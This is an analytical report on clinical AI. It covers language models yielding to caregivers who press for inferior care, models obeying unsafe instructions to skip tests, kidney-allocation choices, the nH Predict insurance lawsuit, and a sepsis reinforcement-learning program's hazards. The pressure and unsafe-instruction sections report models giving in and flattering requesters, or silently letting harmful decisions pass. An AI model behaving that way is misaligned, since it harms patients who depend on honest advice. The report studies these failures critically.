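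The 450 cases came from clinical guidelines and were divided equally between older adults, children and animals. A language model played the caregiver for up to five exchanges. In some conversations the caregiver asked ordinary follow-up questions, and in others the caregiver kept pressing for an inferior option, such as acid-suppressing medicine for a baby who was only spitting up. In that case, Claude Sonnet 5 eventually offered the medicine while still explaining why the baby did not need it.

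The table shows how often the model gave inappropriate advice by the fifth exchange. It covers only cases in which the model's advice was sound when the caregiver first asked without stating a preference.

| Model | Caregiver states no preference | Caregiver presses for inferior care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.2% | 32.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.9% | 33.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 27.5% | 37.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.8% | 44.4% |
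| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.3% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 40.8% | 74.9% |

Most of these failures came after the first reply, so a test with a single question would have missed them. Claude Sonnet 5 gave inappropriate advice in 7.1% of cases when the caregiver first made the request, and in 42.0% after one more message.

The percentages are probably too high, because another language model judged the advice. Two medical trainees checked 60 conversations. In the part of that sample that allowed a comparison between pressure and no pressure, pressure raised the failure rate by 20.0 and 16.7 percentage points according to the two trainees, and by 46.7 points according to the language model. All three judges found an increase, so the effect is credible, though its reported size may not be.

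In 112 cases about older adults, Mishra and colleagues also compared the same request for an inferior option when it came from the patient and when it came from her adult child. Pressure raised the failure rate by 35.4 percentage points when it came from the patient and by 33.4 points when it came from the child, a difference that chance could easily explain. The two requests should not carry the same weight, since a competent woman may refuse a treatment that would help her, but her son may not refuse it on her behalf for his own convenience. Under pressure from a caregiver, the models also rarely asked about the patient's preferences or suggested checking them. They did so in 12.6% of the replies where the advice first went wrong and, when the advice stayed sound, in 17.5% of the final replies.

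Some of what looks like giving in may be reasonable. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate rose to 65.2% when the caregiver argued that the recommended care was unmanageable. If a family can't lift a parent safely, that is relevant to the care plan, and a simpler plan may be better if they would abandon the ideal one. The judge was supposed to take such circumstances into account, but clinicians would be most likely to disagree about these cases.

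Instructing the models to put appropriate care for the patient first, while acknowledging the caregiver's wishes, helped somewhat. In the cases about children, it reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate under pressure from 40.1% to 32.4%, and Claude Sonnet 5's from 56.7% to 42.1%. Families who consult a chatbot at home, with no clinician to check the answer, would still often get bad advice.

### Unsafe instructions at work

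Language models used in hospitals may face pressure from supervisors. In a study published in *Communications Medicine* in September 2026, Mount Sinai researchers gave unsafe instructions to 20 open-weight models, which anyone can download. According to UA.News' *Safety reminders reduced potentially harmful AI choices*, one instruction was to skip recommended follow-up blood tests to reduce workload, and some versions presented the request as urgent or as an order from a supervisor. The model had four options, including obeying, keeping the tests and asking a clinician for help.

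In *Safety reminders reduce unsafe choices in a clinical AI study*, Nordqvist (2026) reports that 20 language models made a potentially harmful choice in 16.6% of responses. A brief reminder to verify a request or refer it to someone else when it conflicted with safety lowered this rate to 10.1%, a reduction of about two-fifths, and 19 of the 20 models improved.

The study produced more than 10 million responses, but they came from only 601 cases, most of them variants of 50 templates. The large number of responses makes the average precise but doesn't make the cases more representative of hospital work. The two overall rates also combine different kinds of instruction, so they don't show how much a supervisor's authority added to the effect of the request itself.

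A model can also fail by letting a harmful decision pass in silence to avoid conflict. *ClinAuth*, a benchmark of models working in medical hierarchies, calls this "clinical omission bias". It would be hard to detect with a test that makes the model pick one of four actions.

### Who gets the kidney

When two patients need the same kidney, one of them goes without, whatever the model recommends. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) gave language models the same choices that earlier studies had put to members of the public. In one set, the patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependants.

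The models mostly agreed with the public when one patient was better placed in every respect, but differed over trade-offs. People generally gave age more weight than drinking habits but would sometimes choose an older patient if the younger one drank heavily and had also had cancer. Two DeepSeek models chose the younger patient regardless, and two other models always chose the lighter drinker. Claude 3.5 Haiku preferred the patient with fewer dependants, the opposite of what most people chose.

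The models also chose against the majority less often than people did, in between 0.2% and 6% of their responses compared with 17%. Dickerson and colleagues argue that it is fair to compare a single model with a whole population because a hospital would use one model repeatedly, so patients would experience its lack of variety.

People often chose to flip a coin when given the option, but the models rarely did. Training on human decisions only partly helped. Each of 132 people had judged 40 pairs of patients, and the researchers trained four models on 30 of each person's decisions and tested them on the other 10. The best model's accuracy in predicting a choice between two patients rose from 58% to 77%, about the same as a simple decision tree's. When the training included coin flips, the models did choose them, but more than 60% of their coin flips were in cases where the person had made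 a definite choice. They also missed more than three quarters of the cases where the person had wanted to flip.

A follow-up, *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026), found the reverse pattern. It compared two patients who were alike except that one had a history of drinking, smoking or drug use that contributed to the illness. 67.6% of people gave the kidney to the other patient, while most models chose to allocate it at random nearly every time. The models agreed that the patient was responsible for the behaviour but rated it unfair to allocate a kidney on that basis (5.6 on a seven-point scale, against 3.9 for people). The result held with the wording "flip a coin". Models can therefore decline to choose between patients, at least when the only difference is one they treat as irrelevant. The follow-up also used newer models, which may explain some of the contrast.

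### What forced choices leave out

All these experiments use written cases, and most allow only a few answers. This makes decisions comparable but excludes ways clinicians often resolve a conflict. The woman with cancer could try one cycle of chemotherapy and stop if it made her too ill. Her doctor could ask a palliative care specialist to see her, or find out that her real fear is dying before a grandchild is born. VALUEPRISM's cases are designed to rule out such alternatives. When Chandak and colleagues dropped the instruction to choose, about 99% of responses still recommended one of the two options, but the prompt presented only those two.

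The answer format can also change the result. For example, GPT-5.2 handled an asthma case far better in free text than when it had to choose a letter. Language models wrote many of the cases, so the tests may over-represent the kinds of dilemma they produce. Physicians' reviews remove implausible cases but can't add kinds of dilemma that the models never wrote.

None of the studies followed real patients, so they can't show how often patients receive care they would not have wanted. They can still show that models differ from one another and change their answers under pressure, which is enough reason to test a product before use.

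### Whose values should govern

Whether a model is wrong to have different priorities from doctors or the public depends on whose priorities it ought to follow.

The patient has the strongest claim where a decision mainly affects her own life, because she bears the consequences and only she can say what three more months of life are worth to her. Patients' preferences can't settle who gets a kidney that two of them want. A more troubling problem can arise even in decisions about a patient's own care, because people often work out what they want while discussing their options. Basu quotes a warning by Allen, Levy and Wilkinson that language models could subtly steer patients during this process. A woman who has just read a model's description of chemotherapy may state a preference that the description helped to create. If the model then followed that preference, it would appear to respect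 her autonomy while partly following its own default.

Professional codes offer some protection, since they oblige an adviser to be honest and to refuse harmful requests whatever the user wants. Under the guidance on relatives, the models in Mishra's study should have asked about the patient. But codes don't settle the hard cases. The four principles are not ranked, and 25 physicians who work with them disagreed sharply on half of VALUEPRISM's cases. Doctors then rely on their own outlooks. Chandak and colleagues cite research in which physicians' beliefs about treatment predicted regional differences in health spending better than patients' preferences did. A model trained on "professional values" could spread one group of doctors' habits to everyone.

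Hospitals can argue that they are responsible for all their patients, not only the one being treated, and that a common policy is fairer than leaving each case to whoever is on duty. Language models' answers may already tend to fit this view. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 208 dilemmas about rare diseases. When justice was at stake, the models chose the option that favoured it 57% to 70% of the time, usually treating justice as dividing resources equally rather than helping those in greatest need. The odds that OpenAI's models favoured autonomy were 5.7 times as high when an individual made the decision as when a committee did.

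Zhao and colleagues call this an authority bias, but they did not vary who decided the same dilemma. Committees mostly decided how to share resources and individuals faced other questions, so the dilemmas may explain the difference. Their "individuals" also seem to include both single doctors and patients. Without a human comparison, we cannot tell whether 70% is too high.

The main objection to institutional values is a conflict of interest. An organisation that pays for care saves money whenever a model recommends less care, and the patient may mistake a budget decision for a medical opinion.

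There is a good case for allocating scarce resources that belong to everyone, such as donated organs, by rules that the public has debated. Dickerson and colleagues show that a model can learn some of the public's preferences from a few thousand decisions. But a majority can be unfair to the people it outvotes. In the follow-up, two thirds of participants would have passed over the patient whose habits had contributed to the illness, and whether that patient could have known about the risk made little difference to their judgements. Hosseini and colleagues point out that there is no consensus that such allocation is justified, so a model that doesn't copy it isn't necessarily misaligned. Supporters of public deliberation could fairly answer that people taking a survey haven't deliberated, and might change their minds after hearing from patients and doctors. Even after deliberation, someone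 has to decide which views a vote may not override.

These answers conflict less if each governs a different kind of decision. Patients would choose among the treatments that professional standards allow, while public rules would determine how scarce resources are shared, and hospitals would apply those rules openly. Many cases will still involve more than one kind of decision. The woman's chemotherapy, for example, also uses a nurse's time and a bed. But the division gives a model's developer the definite task of keeping a recommendation about her interests separate from a judgement about cost.

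Basu describes a proposal for "Values In the Model" labels, based on food nutrition labels, that would disclose a model's default priorities and list those about sharing resources separately from those about individual care. The labels would need separate entries for different fields of medicine, because GPT-5.2 was a full point more aggressive in the chest-discomfort case than in the cancer case. They would also need new measurements whenever the developer changed the model.

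Chandak and colleagues also consider showing clinicians advice from several models with different priorities. The 12 models they tested varied about as much as the physicians did, so a doctor would often see the models disagree. The hospital would still have to choose which models to include, and that choice would shape the advice, just as a single model's defaults would.

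## An insurer's prediction of how long patients need care

In Medicare Advantage, the US government pays private insurers a fixed sum for each member, so an insurer keeps more of the money when its members use less care. Members would otherwise have traditional Medicare, the public insurance for people aged 65 and over. The plans must cover what traditional Medicare covers, including medically necessary stays in a skilled nursing facility, where patients get daily nursing or therapy after leaving hospital, for example after a stroke or a fall.

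UnitedHealthcare, one of the largest of these insurers, uses naviHealth, another company owned by UnitedHealth Group, to manage such stays. naviHealth's program, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will stay. In November 2023, the estates of patients sued the companies, claiming that the program had replaced doctors in decisions to deny coverage.

### What the tool estimates and who decides

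UnitedHealth Group describes nH Predict in a court filing, *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026). The tool uses the experience of similar patients to estimate a patient's length of stay, amount of therapy, recovery of function, risk of returning to hospital and need for help afterwards. An early estimate gives staff time to arrange home care or order safety equipment.

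The company says about 1,500 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, follow patients during their stays and can extend coverage but not end it. It says a coordinator who can't establish that a patient still qualifies refers the case to one of about 122 physicians, who apply Medicare's criteria without relying on nH Predict. A spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth business that bought naviHealth, also called the tool "a guide", according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*.

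The company acknowledges that coordinators use nH Predict to help decide when to review a patient's coverage. The estimate can therefore influence when someone considers whether a stay should end, even if it doesn't affect the decision.

*Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes a patient for whom nH Predict appears to have projected 16.6 days of care. According to the patient's lawyer, naviHealth denied further coverage on day 17. The timing suggests that naviHealth may have based the denial on the prediction, but the two would also match if the prediction was accurate. The patient entered the facility in June 2019, a month before naviHealth began this work for UnitedHealthcare, so the patient probably had a different insurer.

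### What reporters, Senate staff and plaintiffs claim

The health news outlet STAT reported that internal documents set clinical staff a goal of keeping stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected (summarised in InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*). The plaintiffs also allege that the company disciplined or dismissed employees who departed from the estimates, according to FindLaw. No court has ruled on either claim.

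For a stay of 16.6 days, 1% is about four hours. If the goal applied to each patient, coordinators had almost no discretion. If it applied to the average across a caseload, a coordinator could extend one patient's stay only by shortening another's. Either way, coordinators had much less power to approve more days in practice than they had formally.

The Senate staff's strongest findings come from the insurers' own data on prior authorisation, the approval an insurer requires before care begins. UnitedHealthcare refused 1.4% of requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in 2019 and 12.6% in 2022, the first full year in which naviHealth managed these requests. Its refusal rate for all types of care rose only from 7.3% to 7.6%. Medicare had temporarily relaxed some admission requirements during the pandemic, so stricter public rules probably do not explain the rise in nursing facility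 refusals.

These figures count refused admissions, so they don't show how many stays the insurer cut short. They also don't show that nH Predict caused the refusals. A January 2022 presentation described coordinators completing nH Predict "to determine optimal" placement, but UnitedHealthcare told the subcommittee that the wording was a mistake if it implied that the tool decided admissions. The company's 2026 filing states that coordinators have not used nH Predict in any part of prior authorisation since May 2023, which implies that they used it in some part before then.

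Refusals did not fall after that date. In a letter to UnitedHealthcare, two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) put its refusal rate for skilled nursing at 12.9% in June 2024. UnitedHealthcare also refused 66% of requests for inpatient rehabilitation facilities, which offer more intensive therapy, while 16 smaller insurers refused an average of 41%. The company says it doesn't use nH Predict for those facilities. This supports its claim that the tool doesn't drive refused admissions, but it also suggests that the insurer refuses a great deal of care without using it.

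### Where the lawsuit stands

In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The claims for breach of contract and breach of the implied duty of good faith survived. UnitedHealthcare promised in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" make decisions about care, and the remaining question is whether it kept that promise.

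*Order* (2026), issued on 9 March by the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, requires the company to hand over documents about how nH Predict works, whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions, what savings the company expected from buying naviHealth, and how it evaluated and paid the staff involved. The company can withhold the tool's data, rules and source code. The court deferred the question of whether nH Predict determines coverage.

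Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them represent all affected members. The case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. In August 2026 the two sides were arguing over damages. The plaintiffs contend in *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (2026) that members overpaid for plans worth less than UnitedHealth Group had promised. The company wanted to add the defence that courts can't second-guess prices filed with a regulator, and it filed its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) in September. Joanne Barrows and four other policyholders have brought a similar suit against Humana over the same tool in their *Class Action Complaint* (2024).

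The Minnesota case is now about a contract, so the plaintiffs could win without proving that any particular denial was medically wrong, and could lose if physicians made the denials, even if many were wrong.

### Is the error rate 90%?

The plaintiffs allege in their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) that the company knows nH Predict "has a 90% error rate". BenefitsPRO (2023) traces the figure to appeals before federal administrative law judges, who reversed about 90% of the denials that reached them. A judge hears a case only after two earlier levels of appeal have failed, so the figure covers only a few unusually persistent patients.

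The plaintiffs also allege that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. Healthcare Dive attributes that number to an analysis of 2021 denials by KFF, a health policy research organisation, but it is far below KFF's figures for Medicare Advantage. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* reports that patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of refused requests. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), covers 19 insurers in June 2024. It found that 18% of refusals for skilled nursing admissions were appealed, and that insurers reversed 95% of those.

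The table applies each pair of figures to 10,000 denials. It counts every reversal as a corrected mistake and every denial upheld on appeal as correct. The error rate would be lowest if all the denials nobody appealed were right, and highest if they were all wrong.

| | Plaintiffs' figures | Inspector general's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Appealed | 20 | 1,800 |
| Reversed | 18 | 1,710 |
| Never appealed | 9,980 | 8,200 |
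| Lowest possible share of wrong denials | 0.18% | 17.1% |
| Highest possible share of wrong denials | 99.98% | 99.1% |

The plaintiffs' figures are compatible with almost any error rate. By the inspector general's figures, at least one denial in six was wrong, which is serious, but the true share could be almost anywhere above that. Patients with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, in which case the reversal rate would overstate the error rate among denials that weren't appealed. However, the frailest patients may be the least able to appeal, and their denials may be the worst. The one-in-six minimum is also slightly uncertain, because insurers sometimes reverse a denial after receiving records they didn't have the first time.

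None of these numbers measures nH Predict's error, which is the difference between the days of care it predicts and the days the patient needs. A physician can wrongly end a patient's stay even when the tool estimated that patient's needs well. If the company really had stopped using nH Predict for admissions by May 2023, the reversals in June 2024 are evidence about its staff and procedures, not about the tool.

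To get a real error rate, independent clinicians would have to review a random sample of stays, including those that nobody appealed. They would apply Medicare's criteria without seeing the tool's estimate or the insurer's decision. The error rate for denials would be the share of stays ended by the insurer that the clinicians would have continued. The prediction error for each patient would be the gap between the tool's estimate and the day the patient stopped qualifying.

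Actual lengths of stay cannot replace that review because they are a proxy for need, much as cost was in the care-management algorithm. If staff end stays close to the estimates, the records will make the estimates look accurate. In their letter, the senators ask UnitedHealthcare how many notices it issued to end nursing stays, how many patients appealed and won, and how soon another notice followed. Those counts would replace guesses about appeals, but the cases that patients did not appeal would still be unexamined.

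### Three faults behind the same denial

Suppose 100 similar patients enter a nursing facility. Fifty need 12 days of care, 30 need 18 and 20 need 28, an average of 17. The insurer ends coverage on the predicted day for everyone still there. One version of the model wrongly predicts 13 days, and a corrected version predicts 17.

| Patients | Days each needs | Days of needed care lost, prediction of 13 | Days of needed care lost, prediction of 17 |
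|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 18 | 150 | 30 |
| 20 | 28 | 300 | 220 |
| All 100 | 17 on average | 450 | 250 |

Correcting the prediction removes the 200 lost days caused by the poor model. The other 250 remain even though the average is now exactly right, because half the patients need more than the average. A model with more information might identify some of the 28-day patients in advance, but it can't predict an infection that begins on day 10. Someone has to examine the patient at the time and be free to extend her stay.

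Even if the model predicted every patient's needs perfectly, an insurer that wanted to spend less could still end coverage on day 12, and it could use the better predictions to identify which stays would have cost the most. The Senate staff describe a similar choice at CVS, another large insurer. CVS tested a model for inpatient admissions built to "Maximize Approvals" and concluded that the model threatened profits by approving too many cases that the company thought it should deny.

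In December 2022, a UnitedHealthcare working group discussed using machine learning to predict which denials patients would appeal and which appeals would succeed. A director described the goal as making the correct decision early. An insurer could use such a model to withdraw bad denials before patients have to appeal, or to find patients who would accept a bad denial without appealing, and greater accuracy would help with both.

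The patient receives the same notice whichever fault produced it. To tell the faults apart, an investigator needs the estimate, the clinical record and the instructions given to staff. The court's order on staff pay and evaluation therefore matters as much as the documents about the software.

### Who gains from a denial

An insurer loses little when it reverses nearly every denial that patients appeal. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care* gives traditional Medicare's average payment for a skilled nursing stay as $16,000. Of 100 refused admissions, patients appeal 18 and win 17, so 83 refusals stand. At Medicare's average, those 83 save the insurer about $1.3 million, less whatever it spends on other care for the same people. The true saving is smaller because Medicare Advantage plans pay facilities lower rates, but insurers still have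 a clear financial incentive to refuse admissions.

Financial conflicts also affect which tools people build and how they test them. Khan, Sauve and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Patient/Industry Trade-off in Medical Artificial Intelligence* that private funding of medical AI research favours short studies and quick returns over patients' long-term outcomes. They recommend openness about funding, measures that matter to patients, and industry partners with a record of putting patients first. Openness helps readers discount a biased study, but it does much less for a patient whose insurer has already ended her coverage and who usually can't switch insurers right away.

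### The case for prediction and review

Some care is wasteful, and a nursing facility paid by the day has a financial reason to keep patients too long. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, regards insurers' reviews as an important way to coordinate care and reduce its inappropriate use. Patients can benefit too, because many would rather be at home and a good early estimate helps their families prepare.

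A well-tested estimate might also make decisions more consistent. Refusal rates for skilled nursing ranged from 0.4% to 23% across the 19 insurers the inspector general studied, so patients with similar needs probably get different decisions from different companies. But the savings don't automatically go to the public. The senators cite a projection that the government will spend $76 billion more on Medicare Advantage members in 2026 than if they were in traditional Medicare.

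Letting software approve care but never refuse it may not be a safe compromise. In 2021, UnitedHealthcare tested a model that approved some requests automatically and sent the rest to staff. Reviews became faster, but refusals rose. The company said reviewers had found evidence against approval that the original review had missed. That may be right, or reviewers may have been more sceptical of cases that the software had declined to approve. The minutes that Senate staff obtained don't show which happened.

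### Medicare's rules and the WISeR pilot

Under CMS rules that took effect in January 2024, Medicare Advantage plans may use prior authorisation only to confirm a diagnosis or other medical criteria, or to check that care is medically necessary. They may apply their own internal criteria only where Medicare's are not fully established. In a February 2024 memo to insurers, CMS said that plans may use an algorithm to help predict a patient's length of stay, but must reassess the individual patient before ending coverage rather than rely on the prediction alone.

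A requirement to reassess each patient directly addresses the problem of applying a sound average to an unusual patient. It does less to counter an institution's aims, because a physician under pressure to match the estimate can still meet the requirement. The Senate staff therefore recommended rules to keep predictive tools from unduly influencing human reviewers. The inspector general asked CMS to collect data on individual requests, including the type of service and the contractor involved, which would at least expose unusual patterns. CMS did not clearly accept or reject the recommendations in the skilled nursing report.

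Traditional Medicare has rarely required prior authorisation. CMS is now testing more of it in a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction), scheduled to run in six states from January 2026 to the end of 2031. Technology companies use AI to help review requests for selected treatments that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as skin substitutes and knee arthroscopy for arthritis. Only a licensed clinician can refuse a request. The pilot excludes emergency care and services where a delay would put patients at substantial risk, so a wrong refusal should usually do less harm than ending a nursing stay early.

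However, CMS pays the companies a share of the spending they avert, adjusted for their performance on quality measures. They therefore benefit directly from refusing care, much as a Medicare Advantage insurer does. Lower spending alone would not show that the pilot had worked, since refusing useless care and refusing necessary care both save money. CMS could tell the two apart by having independent clinicians review a random sample of refusals, whether or not anyone appealed, and could base the companies' pay on the result.

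## Hazard analysis and a safety case for a sepsis treatment system

The AI Clinician is a research program that recommends drug doses for intensive care patients with sepsis. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues introduced it in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). Its purpose differs from that of the warning scores used on hospital wards, which are meant to detect sepsis.

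Sepsis can lower blood pressure until organs fail. Doctors raise it with intravenous fluids or with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. Too little treatment leaves the organs without enough blood, but excess fluid collects in the tissues, and excess vasopressor can raise the pressure enough to cause bleeding or a stroke. According to *Artificial intelligence in health care*, doctors have traditionally aimed for a mean arterial pressure above 65 mmHg, but no single target suits every patient, and experts still disagree about the balance between fluids and vasopressors. Developers therefore have no agreed set of correct doses for training a program.

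### How the program learns

In reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every situation, from the rewards that follow sequences of actions. The AI Clinician learned from the records of intensive care patients at a Boston teaching hospital, without treating anyone. Komorowski and colleagues divided each record into four-hour steps and defined three things:

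- State. The program sorts patients into 750 groups with similar measurements, such as vital signs and blood tests. It treats everyone in a group alike, however they came to be there.
- Action. There are five dose levels for fluids and five for vasopressors, which makes 25 combinations.
- Reward. The program receives +100 if the patient is alive 90 days after admission to intensive care and −100 if the patient has died, with nothing in between.

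The program counts how often each action in each state led to each possible next state. It then calculates the value *Q* of taking action *a* in state *s*:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = sum over next states *s*′ of *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) × [*R*(*s*′) + *γV*(*s*′)]

*P* is the probability of reaching *s*′, *R* is the reward on arrival, and *V* is the value of continuing from there under the current policy. The discount factor *γ*, set at 0.99, makes later rewards count slightly less. The program picks the action with the highest *Q* in every state, recalculates the values, and repeats both steps until no choice changes.

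Suppose fluids lead half the time to a state worth 80 and half the time to one worth 20, while vasopressors lead to the better state 70% of the time. Fluids are worth 0.99 × (0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 20) = 49.5 and vasopressors 0.99 × (0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 20) = 61.4, so the program recommends vasopressors. The recommendation assumes that the treatments caused the difference in outcomes. If doctors had given fluids mainly to patients who were sicker in ways the records don't show, fluids would look worse than they are.

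### What a survival reward leaves out

The system receives 100 points for each patient alive on day 90, whether the patient has gone home or will need dialysis for life. A reckless dose carries no penalty if the patient survives it. The reward also doesn't account for what the patient would have wanted.

In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, a reply to critics, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) defended the choice by arguing that long-term survival is what matters to patients. They cited trials in which treatments that improved blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels could worsen survival. These trials are a good reason not to reward the program for normal blood pressure, which would be a proxy, as cost was in the care-management algorithm. But they don't show that survival should be the only thing that counts.

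The researchers tested the program on 79,073 admissions elsewhere in the US, where the records showed only deaths in hospital. The test therefore counted patients who died soon after discharge as successes. Among the Boston patients, 11.3% died in hospital and 18.9% within 90 days, so about two in five of these deaths came after discharge.

### Judging a policy from past records

An untested policy could kill patients, so researchers first estimate its effects from records of what doctors did, which they call off-policy evaluation. A common method gives each past patient a weight:

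weight = product over all steps of (probability that the new policy chooses the recorded action ÷ probability that doctors choose it)

This kind of evaluation depends almost entirely on patients whose treatment happened to match the new policy, which can leave little evidence. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), including three of the AI Clinician's creators, trained their own sepsis policy on records from the same Boston database. On average, only 25 of 3,855 test patients had received the treatment it recommended at every step. Even if doctors agree with a policy 70% of the time, the chance that they agree at all 13 steps of an average stay is 0.7¹³, or about 1%. The 25 patients were also unusual, with stays averaging only 3.7 steps.

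One version of the method ranked a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors above all others. The only patients who matched that policy had needed neither treatment, and most of them survived. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) warns that a policy of withholding treatment from critically ill patients could also score well. Doctors almost never withhold treatment from such patients, so the records of patients who died would get almost no weight.

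Komorowski and colleagues replied to similar criticism in 2019 that the AI Clinician gives more vasopressors than doctors do, so a bias towards untreated patients can't explain its score. This rules out the simplest form of the problem, but it doesn't show that the patients with large weights resemble the rest. In the 2018 evaluation, they had assumed that the policy follows its own recommendation only 99% of the time, so that every patient has some weight. But a single disagreement between doctor and policy still makes the numerator of a patient's weight about 2,400 times smaller.

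The size of the estimated benefit is another reason for doubt. The estimated value was 56.9 for the doctors' treatment and 84.5 for the AI Clinician's. If *m* is the death rate and we ignore discounting, the value is 100(1 − *m*) − 100*m*, so 84.5 means that about 8% of patients die. Discounting would make this death rate lower still. The actual death rate in hospital was 16.4%. The program would therefore have to halve deaths by adjusting two kinds of treatment, although the researchers note that attempts to develop new sepsis treatments had failed for 10 to 15 years.

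They also reported that deaths were rarest among patients whose doses matched the program's advice. Gottesman and colleagues found the same pattern for a policy of random doses and for a policy of no treatment. Doctors give the largest doses to the sickest patients, so a large gap between the actual and recommended dose is often just a sign that the patient was very ill.

Komorowski and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the AI Clinician was "nowhere near ready" for use as a medical device.

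### Four hazards

A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm. People can often agree more easily on what would be dangerous than on what would be best. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) used expert opinion and published research to define four hazards for the AI Clinician, covering too little and too much of each treatment. The team combined three of the program's creators with safety specialists from the University of York.

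| Hazard | Patient's condition | Unsafe action | How often doctors took it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Untreated low pressure | Arterial pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid an hour | 53.7% of 29,089 decisions |
| B. Too much vasopressor | Arterial pressure above 95 | More than 0.65 µg/kg a minute | 2.5% of 118,869 |
| C. Missing fluid | Arterial pressure 55 or below, venous pressure 5 or below | No fluid | 54% of 661 |
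| D. Too much fluid | Arterial pressure 75 or above, venous pressure 15 or above, over 10 litres accumulated | More than 240 mL an hour | 37.4% of 9,409 |

Venous pressure here means the pressure in the large veins near the heart. The researchers call it a poor proxy for the amount of fluid in the circulation, but the data included no better measure.

Doctors took the "unsafe" action in more than half of the decisions covered by hazards A and C, which suggests that many of those actions were reasonable. They tended to tolerate low blood pressure in patients who were otherwise less ill. Some patients were probably dying and no longer receiving active treatment, although the researchers had tried to exclude them. Hazard B also has legitimate exceptions, since some patients with bleeding around the brain need unusually high blood pressure.

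To test the program, Festor and colleagues compared its recommendation at each recorded step with what the doctor had done. They repeated this with a range of blood pressure thresholds because there are no agreed limits. The AI Clinician recommended fewer unsafe actions than doctors took for A, B and D, and there was no clear difference for C. But the comparison favours the program, because a doctor's departure from the rules counted as unsafe even if the doctor had a good reason that the record doesn't show.

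### Building the hazards into the reward

The researchers then retrained the program with a penalty of 30 points for each decision that met one of the four definitions. They had found by trial and error that this was enough to change its recommendations. Doctors had taken unsafe actions 21,489 times in 984,269 decisions. The original program recommended unsafe actions 20,079 times and the retrained one 18,929 times, 12% fewer than the doctors.

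Many unsafe recommendations remain partly because the penalty is too small to rule them out. Survival and death are 200 points apart, so a 30-point penalty equals a change of 15 percentage points in the chance of survival. The program will still recommend an unsafe action if the records make it look better than the alternatives by more than that. Grouping patients into states may also contribute, because the program gives everyone in a state the same advice, even if their blood pressures are on opposite sides of a threshold.

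A fixed limit outside the model could block the four actions, but it would also block them for the exceptional patients who need them. A better control would make the doctor confirm such a dose and record the reason.

The retrained program did better on the same rules that had shaped its training. This shows that developers can build a safety rule into the reward, but not that patients would be safer. The researchers did not assess what happened to patients after safe and unsafe decisions. They argue that the change reduced performance only slightly, because the policy's estimated value fell from 99.5 to 90, while the estimate for the doctors was 0. These estimates are hard to believe, because a value of 0 on a scale from −100 to 100 would mean that half the patients died, and fewer than one in five died within 90 days in the Boston data for the 2018 study.

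### What doctors do with the advice

Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, showed the AI Clinician's advice to 24 intensive care clinicians, who thought aloud as they decided how to treat real past cases on a screen. Some ignored the advice, some relied on at least part of it every time, and some accepted or rejected each recommendation as a whole. Others "negotiated", following one part and changing or delaying another. Explanations made clinicians more confident but did not seem to make them agree with the advice more often.

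Negotiation creates a hazard that replaying old records can't reveal, because the program evaluates the two doses as a pair. Suppose it recommends less fluid and more vasopressor. A doctor who reduces the fluid now but delays the vasopressor may leave a patient with low blood pressure almost untreated, which is hazard A, even though the program didn't recommend that combination.

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised experiment that gave 228 US physicians advice from a different sepsis program. On past records, that program had outperformed doctors' decisions overall but had no advantage in some kinds of complex case. The experiment used six complex cases, and an expert panel had rated every possible treatment in advance.

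| Advice shown | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if physicians had always followed it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw one recommendation often improved on bad advice by choosing a neighbouring dose. This result is more encouraging than those of the experiments in which clinicians followed deliberately wrong advice. But their advantage over physicians without advice could be due to chance, and they moved towards the exact recommendation about as much when it was poor as when it was good. The other two formats were meant to leave physicians more room for their own judgement, but physicians did no better with either than with no advice. A hospital therefore can't assume that a less directive display is safer.

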